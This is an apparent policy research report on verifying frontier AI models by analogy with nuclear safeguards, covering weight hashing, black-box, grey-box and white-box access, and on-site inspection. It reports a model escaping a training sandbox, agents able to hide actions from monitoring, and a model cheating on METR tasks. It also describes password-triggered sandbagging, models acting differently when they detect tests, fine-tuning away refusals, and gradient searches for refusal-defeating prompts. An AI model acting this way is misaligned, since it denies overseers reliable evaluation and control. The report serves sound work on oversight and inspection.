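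*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The four premises are best tested separately, since each threatens a different part of the nuclear method.

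### Taking the secret and the capability together

Nuclear material and the designs for enrichment equipment have to be stolen separately, so Khan got no uranium with the centrifuge drawings he stole. But someone who steals a model's weights could reproduce its capabilities without doing any of the research, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. Many of the model's safeguards are also in the weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can remove them and leave the capabilities intact.

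The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that stealing model weights creates risks similar to those of deliberately publishing them, but a thief may leave out every protective measure and doesn't face the legal and commercial pressures that a company does. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, although the report warns that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

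One reply is that developers have other secrets besides the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the weights from the training data and the code, including the architecture (the design of the network). People who download a published model can't rebuild it from scratch without the data and the training code. A thief with only the weights could therefore run the model but would learn much less about how to train its successor.

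Inspectors could leak other secrets besides the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts algorithms, training data and user data as sensitive. An inspection could keep the weights safe and still give away the training recipe, which might fit on a few pages.

Weights can cause harm only with computers and tools, but plutonium also needs facilities to become a weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days, assuming all the necessary facilities are ready. For weights, the comparable steps would be copying the file, renting a server and removing the model's refusals, which might take hours or days.

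What someone needs after that depends on the harm they intend. Attacking thousands of companies at once would take many chips. Getting advice on growing a pathogen takes only one server, but growing it also takes a laboratory. Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale.

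In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage borrows the nuclear term "breakout time", the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. Brundage thinks that for AI it could be hours, minutes or even seconds if the dangerous step is one very specific change, but that the most dangerous activities might also take months.

A copy of the weights transfers the capability, but it is not enough to do harm without computers to run it. Governments therefore have a reason to keep track of computers as well as files.

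### Why the accounts would still balance

Suppose a developer declares one copy of a model at the start of the year, reports no receipts or shipments, and has one copy at the end. The material unaccounted for is zero. It would also be zero if an employee had taken a copy of the file in March. At a plutonium plant, the test's power to detect missing plutonium falls as measurement error grows, but the test has no power to detect a copied file even if the inspector measures without error.

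*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that once someone has access to weights, none of the physical constraints on fissile material limit copying and distribution. Sending the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 11 minutes. Weights have no equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material, because one copy is enough to make any number of others. Inspectors could weigh stolen plutonium after a government returned it, but if a thief returned a drive containing stolen weights, nobody could verify that there were no other copies.

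Nuclear safeguards have never accounted for information either. When Khan took the centrifuge designs, no uranium went missing, so a material balance would not have detected the theft. Safeguards account for the material needed to make use of the designs, and the closest equivalent for AI is the chips. Brundage thinks this parallel is better than many people believe, and that chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear material because their supply chain runs through so few companies.

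Inspectors could also monitor the sites where weights are kept. Brundage's version of an "IAEA for AI" would check that nobody was carrying weights out on thumb drives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model in a small number of physical locations, because monitoring its use would mean monitoring every running copy. Security at those locations would have to stop the developer's own insiders, and the other parties would need a way to verify that security. The paper warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

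If the secret, the hazard and the evidence are one file, inspectors can't account for the weights, but the weights can still be guarded. In nuclear plants, seals and cameras supplement the accounts. For weights, inspectors would have to rely on seals and cameras alone, and a single failure could be impossible to reverse.

### Nothing to weigh

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a simple measurement to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts could check the result against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable method for detecting potential harm from an AI system in advance.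 Interpretability research, which tries to break neural networks into parts that people can understand, has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, but that AI capabilities have no equivalent. A test can show that a model has a capability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one.

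Some features of a model can be counted, such as its weights and the computation used to train it, but these two are only loosely related to capability. Özcan and colleagues treat size as an imperfect proxy for capability and risk. A model that refuses to help with chemical weapons has exactly as many weights as a copy trained to stop refusing, and almost the same training computation.

Inspectors can calculate the chance of missing an 8 kg loss of plutonium because the measurement errors roughly follow a known distribution. Nobody can make that calculation for a model. The result of a capability test depends on the testers' skill and the tools they give the model. It may also depend on whether the model recognizes the test. Rost reports that frontier models can do this with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers accordingly.

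The 8 kg figure used in nuclear safeguards is also an imperfect measure of danger. It began as a provisional guideline, and a government's intentions cannot be inferred from a mass. Governments could agree on a technical rule for models too, such as a maximum score on a particular test, and inspectors could check whether a model complied. Baker and colleagues consider rules of this kind, but they treat whether a given rule would achieve its purpose as a separate, unsolved problem.

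But a rule for models would go out of date sooner. The physics behind the 8 kg figure hasn't changed since 1977, whereas a model with a reassuring score in the spring might be dangerous by the autumn, even with the same file, because someone has found a better way to prompt it or connected it to better tools.

Rost also argues that an inspector has to be as capable as the model to verify its capabilities, a requirement that doesn't apply to measuring uranium. This seems too strong for positive findings. An inspector only has to watch a model break into a computer to learn that it can. The argument is more convincing for negative findings, because a model more capable than its examiners might fail on purpose without their noticing.

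### When the test itself is dangerous

A model takes actions while it is being tested, and those actions can have effects outside the test if the barriers around it fail. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem when they hold a detector against a drum of uranium, because the measurement doesn't change the uranium.

On September 20, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws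 and barred internet access before resuming training on October 1.

OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that building and testing models in-house gets riskier as their abilities increase, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

The September incident shows that a company with plenty of money and expertise can misjudge its own containment, but it is only indirect evidence about inspections because no inspector was involved. An incident at Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, is more relevant. According to OpenAI, Irregular gave the models a hacking exercise in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The name of one fictional target was also a real internet domain, so the models could direct an attack meant for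 the simulation at someone's real system.

Outside inspectors find weaknesses that a developer has missed, even though they may know less about a new model than its developer does and may have to test it on unfamiliar equipment. BNN Bloomberg reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a 2026 pilot review. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

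The danger depends heavily on the kind of test. Giving a model multiple-choice questions on a computer with no network connection carries little risk. Giving it a command line and asking it to break into computer systems is riskier, but it is a much better way to find out whether the model can. The risk is a good reason to restrict where inspectors run such tests, but not to skip them.

### How a hash separates identity from contents

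An inspector can check, without seeing the weights, that a file is the same one as before. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually displayed as 64 letters and digits. It reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running result, so the hash depends on every bit in the file. Changing one bit in an 810-gigabyte file changes about half of the bits in the hash.

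A file's hash is useful for inspections because no one knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash. Finding a matching pair by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. To identify a file from its hash, an outsider can only guess the file, hash the guess and compare. This has no realistic chance of working for secret weights, but if the developer is passing off an unmodified public model as its own, anyone can find out by hashing the public version.

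When the model is tested, the developer would give the inspector its hash. Months later, the inspector could ask for the hash of the file that a server in the data center was about to load. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the largest Llama 3.1 model takes less than 15 minutes. The inspector sees only the 64-character hashes, and if they match, the files are the same. The hash works rather like a seal in nuclear safeguards, which lets the inspector rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

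Someone still has to calculate the hash honestly. A dishonest developer could program the server to display the expected hash and then load a different file. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with information barriers, which could be rigged to display the expected result.

### How far the warhead methods carry over

Warhead inspectors had already faced this problem, because a warhead is also a secret, a hazard and evidence at once. Their best answer was the template test, which compares the inspected warhead with a genuine one. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) calls the genuine warhead a "golden copy".

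Files are much easier to compare than warheads. Small substitutions in a warhead are hard to detect, but comparing hashes reveals even a single changed bit, with practically no chance of error. Just as warhead inspectors would take their reference from a missile on active duty, an AI inspector could pick a server at random while it was answering customers and use its model as the reference, since a developer could hardly serve its customers with a dummy model.

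However, a match proves different things for warheads and AI models. A real warhead is certainly dangerous, so the inspector only needs to know whether the object is real, and a match with a genuine warhead settles that. With an AI model, the inspector usually wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and a match shows only that any findings about the reference model also apply to this copy. The authenticity that Vavrek and colleagues insist on is therefore enough for a warhead template, but someone must also have tested the reference model well.

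Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between identity and behavior. They separate verifying that a developer produced its models and their outputs as claimed from verifying that the models have the required properties. They add that an inspector with a perfect set of tests might still be unable to run them confidentially, or might not know about hidden models that need testing.

Attribute tests are closer to what an AI inspector needs, but a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do badly on them, much as a host that knows the limits can alter a warhead and still pass.

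Leaks also have different consequences. A leaked gamma spectrum might help another country design a weapon, but that country would still need the plutonium, whereas anyone who obtains leaked weights has the working model. But the sensitive part of a spectrum may be only a few numbers, while a thief needs most of a very large weight file. A one-megabyte leak during an inspection would give away about a millionth of a terabyte-sized model. Preventing a leak of that size from growing is probably easier than proving that a spectrum contains nothing sensitive. Small leaks can still expose details of the architecture or the training method, which take up little space.

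### Open models, compressed copies and missing refusals

A model with published weights has lost its main secret, though the developer may still withhold the training data and code, and the hazard remains. An inspector can download the file and study it for as long as they like, without managed access or an information barrier. But they still can't say with confidence what the model is unable to do, because tests have the same limits whether or not the weights are secret. Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of models that adjust their behavior when they detect a test. Inspecting an open model therefore sets an upper limit on what any confidential inspection could achieve, since experts who can't establish something about a model on their own computers won't establish it through a barrier.

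Inspection cannot undo the release of an open model's weights. Özcan and colleagues emphasize that nobody can recall a published model and that users can easily fine-tune away its safeguards. License terms do not help much. People in China allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the license prohibited.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the gap stays that short, guarding a closed model protects the public for a year or two at most before anyone can download a similar one.

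Compressing a model by storing its weights at one byte each instead of two barely changes its answers but gives the file a completely different hash. Reordering the neurons within a layer and rearranging the neighboring tables of weights to match also produces a completely different hash, although the network computes the same thing.

| What is running | Does its hash match the tested file? | How it behaves compared with the tested model |
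|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | The same |
| Copy with the neurons of one layer reordered | No | The same, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Copy at one byte per weight instead of two | No | Nearly the same |
| Copy with the refusals trained away | No | Complies with harmful requests |
| Exact copy with a small add-on file | Yes, for the main file | Possibly very different |

A cooperative developer can make compression manageable by declaring the program that rounds the weights. The inspector can have someone run that program on the tested file and check that the output has the declared hash, which proves where the compressed copy came from. The inspector should still repeat some of the tests on the compressed copy, because a dishonest developer might train a model to behave well before rounding and badly after it. A hash is almost no use for finding stolen copies, since a thief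 can change it by altering a single weight. An investigator would have to compare the models' behavior instead and decide how much similarity counts as a match.

The version without refusals is the most awkward case, because an inspector could tell from the hash that a developer had replaced the tested model with it, but not which of the two was more dangerous. Developers can also store the results of fine-tuning in a small add-on file, which the software combines with the main weights when it loads them. An inspector who hashed only the main file would get a match even though a quite different model was running.

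According to Özcan and colleagues, even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often fail to reveal this. Brundage expects that it may be very difficult to know whether a company has disabled an important safety feature that was slowing its work.

It also matters which version the inspector tests. A model that refuses every request about nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them, and a thief could remove the refusals with a little training. The inspector therefore needs to test a version without refusals to find out what a thief would gain, and that version would also do the most damage if it leaked. Finding out what customers can get from the model requires testing the version they use, with its filters and tools.

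### Four questions for any form of access

Depending on the method, someone inspecting weights may learn only that two files are identical, or that a model gave certain answers, or something about why it gave them. A nuclear inspector can state an amount of material and the accuracy of the measurement. An AI inspector should at least be able to state which capabilities the testers looked for, how hard they tried to bring them out, and how strongly a negative result indicates that the model lacks them.

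Inspection, however, puts the developer at risk. The worst loss would be the complete set of weights, but an inspection can also expose the architecture, the training methods or customers' data, and a badly run test can cause an accident. These risks call for different precautions. For example, a limit on outgoing data might prevent someone from copying out a weights file of several hundred gigabytes, but not a training trick that takes one paragraph to explain.

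An inspection also depends on trusting the people who build the computer, write the software that calculates the hash or runs the test, and have custody of the equipment between visits. Its design is weak if one dishonest party could fake the result alone, and stronger if cheating would require people with opposing interests to cooperate.

Finally, the result has to cover the model in use, including the weights on the servers and any add-on files, filters and tools, as they stand after the latest update. A developer can replace all of these in an afternoon, so an inspector who tested the right model in the morning may need evidence that it is still running that evening.

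## Testing a model only through its answers

In most outside evaluations, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The inspector has only black-box access, which means sending the model prompts and reading its answers without seeing its internals. Developers already allow this because the inspector never gets access to the weights file. But an inspector who sees only answers may miss what the model would do in other circumstances, and the answers can disclose some of the developer's secrets.

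### What happens in a test

The developer first sets up an account for the inspector on its application programming interface (API), through which outside software sends requests to the model. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, gives the dates of one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to OpenAI's new flagship model on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

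The developer also decides which versions of the model to offer. Customers get a model trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen their prompts and its answers. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra with all its safeguards, with the biological classifiers turned off, and in a "railfree" version with neither the biological classifiers nor the trained biological refusals. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports testing both models with their safeguards against hacking turned off.

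The inspector's software then sends the prompts, often thousands of them, and the developer's server runs the model on each one and returns an answer. If the test involves using a computer, the answer may be a command, which the inspector's software runs on a test machine before sending the result back to the model. A person, a program or another AI model grades the answers.

The developer can normally read the inspector's prompts. Its server needs them in readable form to run the model, so whoever controls the server can also record them, unless the test runs in sealed hardware. A contract can forbid recording, but the inspector can't check from outside whether the developer complies. A developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them.

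The developer may also have a say in what the inspector publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says both sides understood that this review covered only confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

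METR still received more than most outsiders do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments use only public information and publicly available products. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the first. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

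### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide "access" into access to the model, information about it and the time allowed.

Besides a chat window, their black-box category can include versions of the model saved during training, a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model produces before it answers.

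Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. For example, the server might return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. An inspector could then learn from a single request that an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of starting with a particular word, instead of sampling millions of answers. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the inspector's own examples as grey-box access, although other researchers often count all fine-tuning as white-box access.

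With white-box access, the inspector can see and change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. The inspector can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and can fine-tune the model toward any objective. The developer can provide all of this through an API or at its own site, without handing over a copy of the weights.

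The information could cover the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model) and tools, the developer's internal test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and chain of thought | Also log-probabilities, control over how the server picks words, and fine-tuning on the inspector's examples | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning toward any objective |
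| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Also detailed testing methods and tool settings | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result |
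| Proposed match in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies that sign it should assess the most serious risks from their models. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. It recognizes three standards that might count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each. The matching is their own interpretation, and they caution that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

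The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators the chain of thought and the least restricted versions of a model for monitoring after release. As part of their case for AL1, Charnock and colleagues argue that the Code likely requires the same access before release, because providing it then would probably carry similar costs and risks. They also think companies can already provide AL2.

They place white-box access beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) urged governments to clarify that the state of the art includes fine-tuning and access to activations. Apollo points out that the Code already lists activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators, and argues that outside evaluators should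 get the same access. Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the comparison is fair, because an inspector who lacks the tools a company needs to check its own model can't fully check the company's work.

### How long evaluators get

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

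Newer testing periods have been both shorter and longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects figures from developers' and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and its work was only spot-checked, so the list may contain errors. According to the list, METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 in 2025, and SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

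SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was longer, running 15 weekdays from first access to final report, but only six of those came after the updated versions arrived. Some evaluators get no early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute, which had been allowed to test Mythos 5.

In a few days, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones for an unfamiliar model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. A short evaluation that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

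### What an inspector can establish from answers

Black-box tests are best at showing that a model can do something. The AI Security Institute built a test network called Zero Energy without planting any route for an attacker, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both found a way in. The institute didn't need the weights to establish this. However, it tested versions without cyber safeguards, and says the result doesn't reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on.

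Such tests can also expose gaps in a model's safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers turned off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

The correction was useful, but it meant the model changed during the evaluation. An inspector can't prove from answers alone that the API is serving the version the developer will deploy. That proof requires separate evidence about the computers running the model.

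Even a straightforward measurement of ability can give an unclear result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in this test than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

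METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks, relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A treaty inspector who suspected the developer of cheating could not rely on scores the developer had supplied.

### What a black-box test can miss

A model may behave badly only when a prompt contains some rare trigger. If a randomly chosen test prompt contains the trigger with probability ε, the chance that at least one of *m* independent prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − ε)^*m*. If ε is 1 in 100,000, an inspector who sends 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior. Raising this to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts.

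If a model is dangerous only when a prompt contains a trigger, it answers like a safe model until the trigger appears, so better statistical analysis of its answers does not help. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the inspector's worst-case error in estimating the risk. The bound shrinks only in proportion to (1 − ε)^*m*, where ε is the probability that a prompt contains the trigger and *m* is the number of prompts. The theorem applies to inspectors who draw their prompts at random. An inspector who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers might do better, but would need some hint of where to look.

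A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could detect this. One team prepared five versions of an open model with 70 billion weights. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had unusual behaviors meant to distract the investigators.

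A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes (simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations). It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average. The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

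With five models and one team of investigators, the study can't give a reliable detection rate. The people who built the models also trained them directly to underperform, which may make the underperformance harder to find than if it had developed by accident. But deliberate training is the relevant case for an inspector who has to consider that the developer itself is cheating.

A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Apollo and OpenAI studied this by editing the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed reasoning about being under evaluation, the rate at which the model secretly broke the rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An inspector can't edit the chain of thought through an ordinary API.

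Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Apollo cites Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model's reasoning mentioned 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test. Tools that examine the model's activations found signs of this suspicion 6.5% of the time. Those tools make mistakes, so the second figure is an estimate, but an inspector who relied on the text alone might have seen about one case in eight.

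### How much more deeper access finds

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from fine-tuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models, each with a bad habit such as leaving out obvious risks or flattering the user's faulty reasoning. The habit appeared only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. Each model had a matching control without the habit.

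The researchers first tried ten known ways of drawing out hidden behavior, such as supplying the opening words of the answer, and collected 100 answers per method from each model. These answers did not distinguish the models with hidden behavior from their controls. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 450 open examples of the behavior, changing only 5% of its weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior learned it more strongly than its control. Changing all the weights would have hidden this difference, because almost any model can then learn almost any behavior.

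The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a published model that sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on examples of these false claims. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter, while training on examples of two behaviors that nobody had found in the model produced none.

An inspector using this method must suspect the behavior and write examples of it, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A developer could offer this kind of fine-tuning through its API.

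The evidence for reading a model's internals is mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They needed no access to the model's internals, but they did need an API that lets the inspector start the model's answer for it or leave out the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They increased success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but one of them, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3% because it gave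 the investigator false leads. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found the opposite. A weaker AI auditor was significantly more likely to identify a secret that researchers had trained into a model when it also had information from the model's internals. The results may differ because this auditor's baseline was a single prompt and answer, while the AuditBench investigator could keep asking questions. Information about internals is probably more useful to an inspector who can't ask many follow-up questions, for instance because time is short.

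Taylor and colleagues also found that training worked better than probes. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been holding back. But an inspector who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was holding back, because measuring its performance after fine-tuning would be enough.

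### What the answers give away

Some outputs that help an inspector would also help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. At each step, the network computes an internal list of numbers and converts it into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently, and an analyst with enough scores can work out the list's length. The length gives some information about the model's size and design, but running a copy would require far more.

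A developer can limit this leak by returning only a few probabilities or none, but the inspector then loses the more precise measurements. Sharing activations and gradients could reveal more, including parts of the weights.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's ordinary answers, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples for training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

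In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

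ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejected "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The advisory's dates also have at least one problem. It places DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. This could be a simple mistake and doesn't show that the broader accusation is false.

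Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for computing power. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question, and the companies' private training records would probably be the best evidence.

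An inspection adds little to this risk if the inspector sees only what paying customers see, since customers already receive far more answers. Special access is more sensitive because an inspector may get an unreleased model, a version without refusals and the raw chain of thought, which the US agencies say distillers seek. A thorough test can easily produce more than the 5,000 answers the Shanghai researchers used, so the transcripts need protection too.

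Defenses against distillation could also interfere with inspections. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An inspector who tests a model through anonymous accounts, to make sure they get the same version as everyone else, would send large numbers of systematic questions and could easily be mistaken for a distiller. Using a declared account would avoid that problem, but it would also let the developer identify the inspector's requests and answer them with a better-behaved model.

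## Letting inspectors work inside the developer's premises

An inspector who needs more access than querying the model provides could work at the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, and leave with only findings. This would be the closest AI counterpart to managed access in nuclear inspections, where inspectors enter a sensitive site under agreed limits. The weights stay in the building, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the inspector's security to protect them. But the inspector depends on the developer for workspace, computers and often permission to publish.

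### How a visit would work

Merging companies have a similar problem, because they remain competitors until the deal closes and competition law restricts what they may tell each other. They therefore put price lists and contracts in a clean room, a physical or online space that only named people can enter. A clean team, often made up of outside advisers, reads the material there and passes on only agreed summaries.

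Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which a few members of the audit team would see the most sensitive information on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries take with visiting auditors. A company can screen the visitors, escort them and have them read documents in a dedicated room. It can give them temporary accounts that expire automatically and open only the files they need. It can also ban wireless connections on devices it doesn't own, and log who connected to which server and what they did.

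With these precautions, an inspection of the weights might run as follows. The developer loads the model onto a server with no internet connection, and the inspector compares the file's hash with that of the model customers use. The inspector types commands at a terminal in the room, or from elsewhere over a link that shows the screen but can't transfer files. A remote session is cheaper, but nobody can stop the inspector from photographing the screen. The results stay on the server until a reviewer has checked any files the inspector wants to take away. Statistical agencies check the output of researchers who analyze confidential census records in the same way. The developer then deletes any altered copies of the model, particularly any whose refusals have been removed.

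Each side still has to trust the other. As with tests through an API, the developer can read the inspector's test material. The inspector can't easily tell whether a server the developer set up is showing the model's real internals. A reviewer who works for the developer could also call an embarrassing result a trade secret, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what the reviewer may remove.

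### What an inspector can do with the internals

The largest Llama 3.1 model computes a list of 16,384 numbers at each of its 126 layers for every token it processes. To build a probe for dishonesty, an inspector records one of these lists, *h*, from each of many answers known to be honest and many known to be lies. A simple fitting procedure finds a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for most of the lies and negative for most of the honest answers. The inspector can then calculate the score for new answers, and a high score is a warning that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

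The inspector can also change the activations while the model runs. If a pattern in them tends to appear when the model treats its situation as a possible test, the inspector can subtract that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo and OpenAI ran a similar experiment on o3 by editing its written reasoning.

Gradients help an inspector find prompts that defeat the model's refusals. The inspector can use them to estimate which changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a forbidden answer, so the search usually takes fewer attempts than trying one wording after another.

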